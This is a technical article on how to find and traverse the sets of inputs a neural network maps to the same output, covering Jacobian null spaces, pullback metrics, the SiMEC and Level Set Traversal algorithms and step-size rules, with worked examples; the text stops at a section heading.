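# Traversing a neural network's equivalence classes to see which inputs it treats as the same

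## What does it mean for a network to treat two inputs as equivalent?

A trained neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another, usually shorter, list. An image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel and returns a probability for each category. The numbers pass through layers, each of which multiplies them by constants called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the same input always gives the same output.

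A classifier for handwritten digits might take the 784 pixel values of a 28 × 28 image and return ten probabilities. Any continuous function from 784 independent numbers to ten must give some different inputs the same output, so some different images must get the same probabilities. The network treats two such images as equivalent only in the sense that their outputs agree. Any difference between them is information the network has discarded.

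The *preimage* of an output is the set of all inputs that produce it. An *equivalence class* is a connected piece of a preimage, meaning that any two of its members are joined by a path along which the output never changes. A *traversal* is a sequence of inputs that an algorithm produces by moving step by step through an equivalence class, so that a person can see what varies while the output stays the same. Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, do this for transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, with an algorithm called SiMEC. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, steer a traversal from one image towards another with an algorithm called Level Set Traversal.

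### Which output has to stay the same

Two inputs are equivalent if they produce the same *output of interest*, the quantity chosen to stay the same. Different choices give different equivalence classes from the same starting image.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define a preimage for each of three choices: the activations of some hidden layer, the logits (the raw scores from which the network computes its probabilities) and the label (the category with the highest score). These nest. If two inputs produce identical activations at a layer, everything computed from that layer onwards is identical too, including the logits, and identical logits give identical labels. So the hidden-layer preimage sits inside the logit preimage, which sits inside the label preimage. (The paper prints the second inclusion sign the wrong way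 round.)

Two further choices fall between the logits and the label. SiMEC holds the full probability distribution fixed. This is slightly looser than fixing the logits, since adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Level Set Traversal uses the probability of a single class, which Balasubramanian and colleagues call the model's confidence in that class. Their *level set* contains the inputs for which this confidence equals a given value, and their *superlevel set* contains those for which it is at least that value. An image that scores 90% goose and 9% duck can share a level set with one that scores 90% goose and 9% tractor, though the two distributions differ.

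Two inputs can get the same confidence for one class and still get different labels. If a network gives "goose" 40%, it labels the input "goose" when every other class scores below 40%, but "duck" when duck scores 50%. If the shared confidence is above 50%, both inputs get the same label, because no other class can score higher.

The output of interest can also be much narrower, such as the activation of a single unit. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports invariant images for 77 individual units in the final layer of a ResNet50, a widely used image classifier.

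How much we learn from finding two equivalent inputs depends on which output we compare. Replacing the grass behind a cow with snow might leave the label at "cow" but lower the confidence from 98% to 71%. The network would then be ignoring the background in its choice of label, but not in the probabilities it assigns. The more closely the outputs must match, the more we learn about the network from a visible difference between equivalent inputs. In a striking example, Jacobsen and colleagues show pictures with plainly different content to which a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, gives exactly the same probabilities over all 1,000 categories.

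### Equal outputs with no path between them

For the function f(x) = x², the inputs 1 and −1 both give 1, so they belong to the same preimage. But any continuous path from 1 to −1 passes through 0, where the output is 0, so no path of constant output joins them. They therefore belong to separate equivalence classes, each with a single member.

The requirement that a path connect equivalent inputs comes from Benfenati and Marta's *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I* (2022), which provides the theory behind SiMEC. They call equal output a "necessary, but not sufficient" condition for two inputs to be in the same class. They illustrate this with the Ackley function, a bumpy surface used to test optimisation methods. In their plot, slicing the surface at one height gives four separate closed curves, so that single level set contains four equivalence classes.

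A walk that starts at 1 will therefore never reach −1, however long it runs, so an image's absence from a walk is not evidence that the network distinguishes it from the starting image. The literature's wording can obscure this limit. The next paper in the series, *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (Benfenati and Marta, 2021), uses "class of equivalence" for the whole preimage of an output and, in one passage, for all the points with a given label.

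Disconnection may matter less for real networks than the one-variable example suggests, because extra input dimensions tend to create paths between points that would otherwise be disconnected. If we give the function a second input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂², the preimage of 1 becomes a circle. A path along the circle now connects (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for such detours in GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier. They took two photographs of the same class, both with a cross-entropy loss of about 0.0001 or lower. (The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives that class, so 0.0001 is near certainty.) They blended one photograph into the other along a straight line, measured the loss at 1,000 evenly spaced points, and found that it rose to a peak between them. They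 adjusted the image at the peak, changing it only at right angles to the line, until its loss fell, and then connected the two photographs by two straight segments through the adjusted image. Along this detour the loss stayed below 0.001, which means a probability above 99.9%. The adjustment was small, with a largest pixel change of 1 to 5% of the largest pixel value in the image.

Across 5,000 pairs of same-class photographs, the median peak on the straight line was 0.47 above the loss of the worse endpoint, which means the label's probability fell by a little over a third. When one member of the pair was a picture of something else, altered until the network gave it the same label, the median was 5.30, and the probability fell by a factor of about 200. In the paper's worked example, such a pair was still connected by a low-loss path, but finding it took several rounds of detours instead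 of one.

This is decent but incomplete evidence that high-confidence regions are connected. Vrabel and colleagues sampled 500 points on each repaired path, so they could have missed a narrow spike between samples. Their general claim, that arbitrary inputs with the same prediction are connected in this way even in untrained networks, is a conjecture with a sketch of a proof. The result also concerns superlevel sets, which can be connected when the corresponding level set is not. For example, if f(x) = exp(−x²), the inputs with output of at least 0.9 form one unbroken interval, but only its two endpoints have output of exactly 0.9, so the level set is disconnected.

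### Equal within a tolerance

A computer takes steps of finite size and rounds its arithmetic, so in practice two inputs count as equivalent when their outputs differ by less than some small tolerance. Unlike exact equality, this relation is not transitive. With a tolerance of 0.01, input A can be equivalent to B, and B to C, even though the outputs for A and C differ by almost 0.02.

Small drops in confidence add up over a long walk. Suppose the starting image gets a confidence of 0.90 and each step lowers it by 0.005. Any two neighbouring points pass an equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.01, but after 100 steps the confidence is 0.40, and the label may well have changed.

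The remedy is to compare each point with the start of the walk as well as with the point before it. Both algorithms frame equivalence this way. Benfenati and colleagues state the guarantee for SiMEC as a bound on the difference between the current probabilities and those of the original input. Level Set Traversal stops the walk once confidence in the original class falls more than a set amount below its value at the source image. A rise in confidence never stops the walk, so the walk stays inside a superlevel set.

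Approximate equivalence holds only between an input and the starting point. Two inputs that are each within 0.01 of the start can differ from each other by nearly 0.02. A fixed threshold, such as the loss of 0.001 that Vrabel and colleagues use, avoids this problem because an input either meets it or doesn't, regardless of the route taken to reach that input. However, two inputs that meet the threshold can still have different outputs.

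### A case small enough to solve by hand

For example, a network with two inputs and one logistic unit might compute z = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and then apply the S-shaped function 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which gives an output between 0 and 1. Different values of z always give different outputs, so the output stays constant exactly when 3x₁ + 4x₂ does.

At (0.2, 0.1), the sum is 1 and the output is about 0.73. Moving in the direction (4, −3) to (0.6, −0.2) gives a sum of 1.8 − 0.8, which is also 1. For any t, a step of t(4, −3) changes the sum by 12t − 12t = 0, so the equivalence class of (0.2, 0.1) is the whole straight line through it in that direction. All the other classes are lines parallel to it. A step of the same length as the first, from (0.2, 0.1) in the direction (3, 4), leads to (0.5, 0.5), where the sum is 3.5 and the output is about 0.97.

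The classes can still be straight parallel lines in a network with more layers. In their first paper, Benfenati and Marta analyze a two-layer network that computes ln(1 + (1 + exp(2x₀ + x₁))⁴). This function depends on the inputs only through 2x₀ + x₁, so its classes are parallel lines along (1, −2). Benfenati and Marta recover these lines from the *pullback metric*, which measures the length of a small step in input space by how much it changes the output.

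In these examples, the direction that leaves the output unchanged is the same everywhere. In most networks it varies from point to point, and the classes curve. Bradshaw (2026), in *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back*, distinguishes changes that leave a model's output the same at one particular input from changes that do so at every input. There are many changes of the first kind, but often none of the second except making no change. Suppose a model predicts one number from the shape of a molecule. Rotations in space form a three-dimensional family, and keeping the prediction fixed removes one dimension. A typical molecule therefore has a two-dimensional family of rotations that leave the prediction unchanged, even if the model has learned nothing about rotational symmetry. Finding one such rotation for one molecule doesn't show that the model is invariant to rotation.

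### Counting the directions

The same subtraction works for classifiers. A *null direction* at a point is a direction in input space along which the output's rate of change is zero at that point. The digit classifier has 784 inputs and ten probabilities. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their rates of change sum to 0, and if nine of those rates are zero, the tenth is too. A null direction therefore has to satisfy nine linear conditions on 784 unknowns, which leaves at least 784 − 9 = 775 independent null directions. This holds for any weights, at every point where the network is differentiable. Bradshaw calls the corresponding bound for single-output models "a counting argument, not an architectural assumption".

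Benfenati and Marta (2024), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, give 784 − 10 = 774 for this case. That treats the ten outputs as independent, which is right for logits and one too few for probabilities. Other outputs of interest give other counts:

| Output of interest | Independent conditions | Null directions guaranteed, out of 784 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | none, away from a boundary between labels | 784 |
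| Confidence in one class | 1 | 783 |
| Full distribution over ten digits | 9 | 775 |
| Ten logits | 10 | 774 |
| Activations of a layer with 128 units | 128 | 656 |
| Activations of a layer with 1,000 units | up to 784 | none |

An input can have a null direction even if every movement away from it changes the output. For example, the function x² has zero slope at x = 0, so its one direction is null there, but any movement changes the output. The theorems that relate the number of null directions to the size of the class exclude such points. Where the conditions are independent throughout, the class is a smooth surface with exactly as many dimensions as there are null directions.

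A surface of 774 or 775 dimensions is far too large to map, so any traversal of a class this size samples only a small part of it. Benfenati and Marta consider building a grid over the surface by branching out from each point along all the null directions at once, but this would produce 2⁷⁷⁴⁰ points after ten rounds, a number with more than 2,300 digits. They therefore propose following a single walk, picking one null direction at random at each step.

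### Neighbouring methods, and what a traversal is for

Whereas a traversal changes the input and keeps the output the same, an *adversarial example* changes the output through a change to the input that is usually too small for a person to notice. Attacks of this sort mostly move the input along the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest, while a traversal moves at right angles to it. In the logistic unit, the gradient points along (3, 4) and a traversal moves along (4, −3).

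A *counterfactual* is the input changed as little as possible to flip the unit's label. If the label switches at an output of one half, the nearest switching point to (0.2, 0.1) is (0.08, −0.06), which is 0.2 away. The counterfactual lies just beyond that point.

A *saliency map* scores each input feature by its influence on the output at one input, and produces no new inputs. For the logistic unit, gradient-based scores for x₁ and x₂ would be in the ratio 3 to 4. Read as separate measures of importance, these scores don't show that raising x₁ by 4 while lowering x₂ by 3 leaves the output unchanged. A traversal can reveal such combinations.

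Researchers hope to use these methods for several purposes. Balasubramanian and colleagues look for "blind spots", regions where a person would see a different object but the classifier's confidence barely changes. One of their walks leads from a photograph of a goose to an image that looks like a Scottish terrier, while the classifier's confidence in "goose" stays very high throughout. Benfenati and colleagues want to learn which features of an image or sentence a transformer is sensitive to, and to generate alternative inputs that get the same prediction. In earlier work, Benfenati and Marta also proposed the equivalence class as a source of realistic new training samples. That last use seems optimistic insofar as it relies on the class alone, because the definition requires only constant output, and a walk through 775 dimensions can meet that requirement without staying close to anything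 that resembles a digit.

Every classifier with more inputs than outputs has many equivalent inputs, so producing some of them shows nothing about a particular network. They become informative when they differ in a way that ought to matter. Jacobsen and colleagues use this idea to define an *invariance-based adversarial example* as an input that is in the same preimage as the original but that an "oracle", such as a human judge, would classify differently. The oracle has to be external because the network's output is the same for both inputs.

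## Which changes to an input leave the output the same?

Over a small enough step, a smooth network behaves almost like a linear function, so linear algebra can find the steps that leave its output unchanged. Suppose the network takes n numbers and returns m. Its *Jacobian* J at an input x is the m × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j increases and the other inputs stay fixed. A small step v changes the output by approximately Jv, with an error that shrinks faster than the step.

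A null direction is a vector v for which Jv = 0. Sums and multiples of null directions are also null, so they form a flat space, the *null space* of J. Its dimension is n minus the rank of J (the number of independent rows).

A network with three inputs and the outputs z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₂ + x₃ has a Jacobian with rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). A null direction v must satisfy v₁ + v₂ = 0 and v₂ + v₃ = 0, so it must be a multiple of (1, −1, 1). If we raise x₁ and x₃ by some amount and lower x₂ by the same amount, neither output changes.

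### Measuring a step by what it does to the output

The null space separates the steps that matter from those that don't, but it doesn't rank the steps that matter. For that we need a length. Let g be a rule for measuring changes in the output, written as a symmetric m × m matrix that gives every non-zero change a positive length. The simplest choice is the identity matrix, which gives ordinary Euclidean length. The pullback metric is then the n × n matrix JᵀgJ, and the squared length of an input step v is

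vᵀ(JᵀgJ)v = (Jv)ᵀg(Jv).

The right-hand side is the squared length of the output change Jv. Since g gives zero length only to a zero change, a step has zero pullback length exactly when it is a null direction. The choice of g therefore affects how sensitive the network appears to be in the other directions, but not which directions are null.

In the example, with g equal to the identity, JᵀJ has the rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the squared length of the output change for a step of length 1 in that direction:

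| Eigenvalue | Direction v | Change in (z₁, z₂) | Change in z₁ − z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, −1) | (1, −1) | 2 |
| 3 | (1, 2, 1) | (3, 3) | 0 |

If z₁ and z₂ are the logits of a two-class classifier, we can hold the probabilities fixed instead of the logits themselves. The softmax probability of the first class is 1/(1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂))), which depends only on z₁ − z₂ = x₁ − x₃. Any step that changes x₁ and x₃ equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, whatever it does to x₂, so the null space grows from one dimension to two. It now includes (1, 2, 1), the direction to which the logits respond most strongly, because a step in that direction changes both logits by the same amount.

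The same happens with more classes. If p is the vector of probabilities, P the diagonal matrix with p on its diagonal, and J_s the Jacobian of the logits, the Jacobian of the probabilities is (P − ppᵀ)J_s. *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks* (Tron and Fioresi, 2024) proves that if no probability is exactly zero, P − ppᵀ sends only one direction to zero, the one that raises every logit equally. Softmax probabilities are never zero, which is why the earlier count for the digit classifier differed by one between logits and probabilities.

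In all these cases the null directions are the same at every input. If the first output is instead z₁ = x₁² + x₂, they vary with the input. The first row of the Jacobian becomes (2x₁, 1, 0), and the null direction is (1, −2x₁, 2x₁), which is (1, −2, 2) where x₁ = 1 and (1, −4, 4) where x₁ = 2. The equivalence class through (1, 0, 0) is now the parabola of points (t, 1 − t², t² − 1), on which z₁ stays at 1 and z₂ at 0. A straight step of any size along the null direction leaves this parabola, so a walk has to recompute the Jacobian as it goes.

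### From null directions to whole classes

To get from these local directions to whole classes, Benfenati and Marta treat a network as a chain of smooth maps between *manifolds* (curved spaces that look flat close up). They put a metric on the last manifold and pull it back through the layers to the input. The result is a *singular* Riemannian metric, which gives some non-zero steps zero length.

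The *pseudolength* of a curve in input space is the sum of the pullback lengths of the tiny steps that make it up. It equals the ordinary length of the path that the output traces as the input moves along the curve, so it is zero if and only if the output stays constant. A curve therefore stays within an equivalence class exactly when it follows a null direction at every point.

If v(x) is a null direction that varies smoothly with x, solving the differential equation γ′(t) = v(γ(t)) with γ(0) = p gives a curve starting at the input p along which the output is constant. The class of p is the union of all such curves, and SiMEC approximates one of them.

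If the Jacobian has rank m at every input, each class is a smooth surface of dimension n − m. Every input belongs to exactly one class, so the classes partition the input space. Geometers call such a partition a *foliation* and its pieces *leaves*. In the parabola example, each pair of values (z₁, z₂) has one leaf, and the parabolas fill the three-dimensional space without crossing.

Benfenati and Marta define two inputs as equivalent if the pseudodistance between them is zero, where the pseudodistance is the greatest lower bound on the pseudolengths of the curves that join them. They then argue that two inputs are equivalent exactly when a curve of constant output joins them, but their proof assumes that some curve attains the bound, which isn't always true. For example, the output (x₁² − 1)exp(x₂) is 0 on both the line x₁ = 1 and the line x₁ = −1. Crossing from one line to the other at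 a fixed x₂ takes the output down to −exp(x₂) and back, which gives a pseudolength of 2exp(x₂). Moving along either line adds no pseudolength, so we can first move to a very negative x₂ and make the crossing as short as we like. The pseudodistance between points on the two lines is therefore zero, yet no path of constant output joins them. For a traversal, the definition by paths is the right one, and the results about leaves still hold under it.

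### Which assumptions do real networks strain?

Benfenati and Marta assume that each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds constants and applies an *activation function* that is smooth and has a smooth inverse. Their theory also requires weight matrices of full rank (the highest rank their shape allows) and a Jacobian whose rank is the same everywhere.

ReLU, the common activation function that returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise, isn't smooth because it has a corner at zero. Benfenati and Marta exclude it and suggest smooth substitutes. Transformers mostly use smooth functions, so Benfenati and colleagues consider the theory applicable to them. But the functions also need an inverse, and GELU, one of those they name, doesn't have one. It dips below zero for negative inputs and turns back up at about −0.75, where its slope is zero. Softmax has no inverse either, although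 Benfenati and Marta list it among the functions that qualify. For softmax this is harmless, because it loses only one dimension, and which one is known.

Full-rank weights are a mild assumption. Benfenati and Marta note that a matrix whose entries are drawn at random, for example from a uniform or Gaussian distribution, has full rank with probability 1. This applies to a network before training, but training could bring a matrix very close to losing rank, which in practice matters almost as much as losing it.

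Of the assumptions, I expect constant rank to fail most often, and full-rank weight matrices don't guarantee it. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units, σ(x + 1) and σ(x − 1), where σ is the logistic function. The output unit subtracts the second from the first and applies σ again. Both weight matrices have full rank, but the output peaks at x = 0 and falls on either side, so the Jacobian has rank 0 at the peak and rank 1 everywhere else. The rank changes because the network widens (from one number to two) and then narrows (from two to one), as the feed-forward layers of a transformer do on a larger scale.

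For a smooth function, Sard's theorem implies that the outputs whose preimages contain points of reduced rank form a set of measure zero. Almost every output therefore has a preimage that is either empty or a smooth surface of the expected dimension. The theorem does not rule out points where the rank is full but one direction has almost no effect, and these turn out to be common.

### Finding null directions without the full metric

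SiMEC diagonalises the n × n pullback metric at every step, and Benfenati and colleagues give the complexity as O(n³). For a 224 × 224-pixel colour image, n is 150,528, and storing the metric alone would take about 90 gigabytes in single precision.

When the network has far fewer outputs than inputs, this is mostly wasted effort, since the metric has at most m sensitive directions. A thin *singular value decomposition* of the Jacobian finds them directly. It writes J as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors in input space and Σ holds a non-negative number, the singular value, for each. The columns with non-zero singular values span the sensitive directions, and the squares of those singular values are the non-zero eigenvalues of JᵀJ. (For a metric g = LᵀL other than the identity, the same works with LJ in place of J.)

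The computation takes on the order of m²n operations. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 6,000 times fewer than n³ for a ten-class digit classifier with 784 pixels, and about 23,000 times fewer for 1,000 classes and 150,528 pixels. We also have to compute J, which takes one backward pass (the gradient calculation used in training) per output. The reduction shrinks as m approaches n, and networks with as many outputs as a language model's vocabulary need other methods.

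We then don't need a list of null directions at all. To turn any vector w into a null direction, subtract its components along the sensitive ones:

w − V_r(V_rᵀw),

where V_r contains the columns of V with non-zero singular values. In the first example, start with w = (1, 0, 0). Its component along (1, 0, −1) is (1/2, 0, −1/2), and its component along (1, 2, 1) is (1/6, 1/3, 1/6). Subtracting both leaves (1/3, −1/3, 1/3), which is a multiple of (1, −1, 1), as it should be.

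Projection also avoids an arbitrary choice of eigenvectors. When hundreds of eigenvalues are zero, their eigenvectors aren't unique, because any rotation of them within the null space works equally well. SiMEC picks at random from whichever set the solver returns, so its walk depends partly on the solver. If w is drawn from a Gaussian with equal spread in all directions, its projection favours no null direction.

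### The same null space from Fisher information

A second group of researchers reached the same null space from statistics. Fisher information normally measures how much a probability distribution changes when a model's parameters change. Grementieri and Fioresi (2021), in *Model-centric Data Manifold*, take the derivative with respect to the input instead. Later papers in this line call the result the *data information matrix*:

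D = Σᵢ pᵢ (∇ log pᵢ)(∇ log pᵢ)ᵀ,

where ∇ log pᵢ is the gradient, with respect to the input, of the log-probability of class i.

This is a pullback metric too. If J_p is the Jacobian of the probabilities, D equals J_pᵀgJ_p, where g is the diagonal matrix with entries 1/pᵢ, so a change from 0.01 to 0.02 counts for much more than one from 0.50 to 0.51. Because these entries are positive, D has the same null directions as J_pᵀJ_p. Grementieri and Fioresi started from an image of a handwritten digit and moved along these directions. The image grew steadily noisier, but the classifier kept assigning a high probability to the original digit. Novelli, Tron and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Manifold Learning*, therefore call these "noise directions". Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Adversarial attacks on neural networks through canonical Riemannian foliations*, instead used a foliation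 orthogonal to these leaves to construct adversarial attacks, which aim to change the output.

Much of this literature concerns the foliation that the sensitive directions might form, which Tron and Fioresi call the "data foliation", rather than the one that the null directions form. The prediction changes along the leaves of the data foliation, so they are not equivalence classes, though readers familiar with SiMEC could easily mistake them for such.

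Such leaves may not exist. If we move forward along two sensitive directions in turn, then back along each, we can end up displaced in a direction that no combination of sensitive directions provides. The direction of that displacement is called a *Lie bracket*. The sensitive directions fit together into surfaces only if every bracket is a combination of sensitive directions. Tron and Fioresi checked this at 100 random points for networks trained on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. All the networks had nine sensitive directions. Including the brackets left the number of independent directions at nine with ReLU, but raised it to an average of 44.84 with GELU and to 45 with a sigmoid activation. Nine directions form 36 pairs, each with one bracket, so a total near 45 means that nearly every bracket in the smooth networks added a new direction.

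Wherever the rank is constant, the null directions are tangent to surfaces on which the output stays the same. A smooth transformer therefore has equivalence classes of the kind SiMEC needs, even though its sensitive directions needn't form surfaces.

In a ReLU network, the logits are a linear function of the input between the boundaries where some unit switches on or off. Within each of these regions, the null and sensitive directions therefore stay the same and the leaves are flat. At a boundary, both sets of directions can change abruptly. Tron and Fioresi prove that the points where the rank changes have measure zero. Novelli and colleagues prove that, for typical weights, the sensitive subspace jumps at the boundaries and no choice of smooth vector fields can remove the jump. They repair this by setting the subspace to zero on the boundaries, which gives a generalised foliation of the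 whole input space, where leaves can have different dimensions.

Novelli and colleagues describe the change as immaterial for machine learning because it affects a set of measure zero. I think it matters more for a walk, because every boundary point in the repaired foliation is its own leaf, so the other leaves stop at the boundaries. The foliation therefore doesn't determine how a path should continue on the far side, and a long walk in a ReLU network will cross many boundaries.

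### Deciding which eigenvalues are zero

On a computer, an eigenvalue that should be zero comes out as a small number. Benfenati and colleagues warn that it can even be negative, although a true pullback metric has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the rank therefore requires a threshold below which an eigenvalue counts as zero. The number of eigenvalues above it is the *numerical rank*.

A common default sets the threshold at the largest singular value times the larger dimension of the matrix times the relative rounding error, which is about 10⁻⁷ in single precision. For a Jacobian with 784 columns, this treats a direction as null if its effect is less than about a ten-thousandth of the strongest direction's. The same rule is much cruder when applied to JᵀJ, which is a second reason to decompose J instead. The eigenvalues of JᵀJ are the squares of J's singular values, so the rule treats a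 direction as null if its effect is less than about a hundredth of the strongest direction's.

The threshold also affects the length of SiMEC's steps, since by default the algorithm scales each one by the square root of the ratio of the smallest non-zero eigenvalue to the largest. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 10⁻⁴ and a rounding residue of 10⁻¹⁰. Counting the residue as non-zero reduces the factor from 0.01 to 0.00001, which makes each step a thousand times shorter.

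Small eigenvalues can come from a classifier's confidence as well as from rounding. A confident classifier has directions that are nearly null for its probabilities but not for its logits. In the two-class example, the one non-zero eigenvalue for the probabilities is 4(p₁p₂)², which falls from 0.25 when both classes have probability one half to 4 × 10⁻⁸ when one has 0.9999. The Fisher version, 2p₁p₂, falls more gently, from 0.5 to 0.0002. The logits' eigenvalues stay at 1 and 3 throughout.

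Tron and Fioresi's measurements fit this pattern. They computed the eigenvalues of the data information matrix for a digit classifier with 98% accuracy, at 10,000 points from each of several datasets. On their logarithmic scale, the median of the largest eigenvalue was −3.10 for MNIST images and 1.17 for random noise. The median of the ninth eigenvalue, the last non-zero one, was −13.40 for MNIST and −6.66 for noise. If the scale is base 10, the ninth median for MNIST is about 20 billion times smaller than the first. They also plotted the tenth eigenvalue, which should be exactly zero in theory, to show where rounding error begins. The same check works for any classifier with a softmax output, because any non-zero value computed for the corresponding eigenvalue is numerical error.

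They take the small values as evidence that the training images lie close to points where the rank drops. They also observe that near-certain probabilities alone shrink the eigenvalues, and I find this second explanation sufficient. By their lemma, softmax never completely removes a further direction, so a real loss of rank would have to appear in the Jacobian of the logits. Comparing that Jacobian's singular values on digits and on noise would distinguish the two explanations.

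For a traversal, it seems more sensible to base the threshold on how much output change we will accept. A step of length h along a direction with singular value s changes the output by about sh. If we accept a change of 0.001 per step and take steps of length 0.1, we can treat any direction with a singular value below 0.01 as null. This makes the null space larger and the equivalence approximate.

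### How many directions does a vision encoder respond to?

The same questions arise for an *encoder*, a network that returns a vector describing the image instead of class probabilities. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) asked them in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, before the SiMEC paper appeared at NeurIPS. They treat the representation as a function and look for inputs with the same representation as a chosen image, reasoning that a model will treat any input with a lizard's representation as a lizard. They also ask what the local geometry of such a set is and how its local pieces connect.

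Counting dimensions reveals some of the changes that don't affect DINOv2-S, a small vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. It cuts an image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels in three colours, or 588 numbers each, and converts every patch linearly into 384 numbers before the first layer. Each patch therefore has at least 204 independent null directions, along which changes don't affect the converted patch. Unusually for null directions, steps of any size along them leave all later activations unchanged, because the conversion is linear and the same for every image. If the output is only the 384-number vector that summarises the image, the bound is far larger, at 150,144 null directions out of 150,528 for a 224 × 224 image.

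Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, measured how strongly DINOv2-S responds to the remaining directions. They studied how small changes to the 384 numbers that represent a patch after the first transformer block affect the final summary vector. They drew random vectors u at the output and ran one backward pass for each, which returns Jᵀu without computing the whole Jacobian J. The average of (Jᵀu)(Jᵀu)ᵀ over many draws is an unbiased estimate of JᵀJ. This took 35 seconds for 100 images on one graphics processor.

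The strongest 64 of the 384 directions account for 76.5% of the total squared sensitivity. The other 320 have smaller but nonzero effects. A step along the strongest of them has 17.3% of the effect of a step of the same length along the top direction. Saini and colleagues also state that at least 89% of pixel directions leave the main term of their image distance unchanged to first order. That figure follows from their keeping only 64 directions (64/588 is about 11%), so it describes their distance measure, not the encoder.

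Their matrix is also an average over images and patch positions. A direction is null for the average only if it is null for every image and position, so the average can miss directions that are null at one input. But the leading directions don't seem to vary much from image to image. The 64 strongest directions for a single image overlapped with the average ones by a median of 0.72, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.17. Two ways of estimating the directions for the same image agreed no better, at 0.69.

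Chung and Kim (2026) compared 26 encoders in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*. They estimated the leading singular values of each encoder's Jacobian from 32 random probe directions and summarised them as (Σσ)²/Σσ², which they call Jacobian effective rank. This rank ranged from 14.1 for a large ConvNeXt trained to classify labelled images to 29.9 for SwAV, which was trained without labels.

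These encoders may respond to more than 14 to 30 directions. The formula gives a higher score when the singular values are more even, and it doesn't count the non-zero ones. For the first example in this section, with singular values 1 and √3, it gives 1.87, although the rank is 2. Directions outside the probed set are unmeasured and may not be null. With 32 probes, the score can't exceed 32, even if the encoder is sensitive to more directions. This limit clearly affects the comparison with untrained networks. On random noise images, the trained encoders averaged 18.4 and untrained copies with the same architectures averaged 30.9, which is so close to 32 that the true gap may be considerably larger.

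## How does a walk stay in the equivalence class over many steps?

Moving along a null direction keeps the output unchanged only to first order, and the null directions vary from point to point, so a walk has to recompute them after every short step. Even then, it slowly leaves the class, at a rate that depends on step length, the curvature of the class, and whether the walk checks the output along the way.

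### SiMEC and SiMExp, line by line

The version of SiMEC that Benfenati and colleagues published at NeurIPS starts from a trained network, an input x⁽⁰⁾ and a number of iterations, which is 1,000 in their experiments. For a transformer, x⁽⁰⁾ is an *embedding*, the continuous vectors into which the model converts image patches or pieces of text before its first layer. Each iteration has six steps:

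1. Run the network on the current point x⁽ᵏ⁾ and take the metric on the output there (the identity, in their case).
2. Compute the pullback metric JᵀJ at x⁽ᵏ⁾.
3. Diagonalise it and collect the eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is zero.
4. Pick one of these eigenvectors, v, at random.
5. Set a step length δ.
6. Move to x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ᵏ⁾ + δv.

SiMEC also has to project the point into a *feasible region*, a box of values that the embedding layer could plausibly produce. The pseudocode does this once, after the loop, while the accompanying text puts it at the end of every iteration. The projection generally doesn't follow a null direction, so it changes the output. Projecting at every iteration carries this error into the rest of the walk, while projecting only at the end may leave earlier points outside the box.

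A walk can also change only chosen patches or words, with the rest of the input fixed, by using only the Jacobian columns for those parts.

The companion algorithm, SiMExp, is meant to leave the equivalence class. It is identical except that it picks a random eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue λ, so a step of length δ changes the output by about δ√λ. For example, a step of 0.01 changes the output by about 0.01 if the eigenvalue is 1, and by about 0.0001 if it is 0.0001. SiMExp has no target class, and because an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, one step can undo the previous one.

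### How long should a step be?

In the October 2024 preprint, Benfenati and colleagues set the step size δ to 1/√λ_max for SiMEC and to twice that for SiMExp, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the pullback metric. They treat the walk as Euler's method (repeated straight steps) for the differential equation γ′ = v(γ). A standard theorem about such equations suggested to them a step of one over the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which its output can change as the input changes. √λ_max is a local estimate of that rate.

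The network's Lipschitz constant looks like the wrong constant here, because it describes the most sensitive direction, which a null step avoids. The theorem concerns the right-hand side of the equation, which here is the null direction v, so the relevant rate is how fast v turns as the input moves.

The rule also makes the step too large when a classifier is confident, because the eigenvalues for its probabilities shrink. In the earlier two-class example, the step grows from 2 when both classes have probability 0.5 to 5,000 when one has probability 0.9999.

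The published rule is

δ = η √(λ_min / λ_max),

where λ_min is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue and η is a multiplier, set to 1 or 10 in the experiments. Benfenati and colleagues justify it by analogy with a locally linearised dynamical system. The step now never exceeds η, and multiplying all the outputs by a constant doesn't affect it. They use the same rule for both algorithms, and expect SiMEC to be more sensitive to η because it has to follow its curve closely.

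However, the ratio doesn't measure curvature either. If a network has only one non-zero eigenvalue, as any network with a single output does, λ_min equals λ_max and every step has length η, no matter how sharply the class bends.

With more classes, the steps can become tiny. If the eigenvalues of SiMEC's metric were spread as widely as those Tron and Fioresi measured with the Fisher version (about ten orders of magnitude, if their scale is base 10), the step would be about 0.000007η. A thousand steps with η = 1 would then trace a path of length 0.007.

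### Drift on a circle

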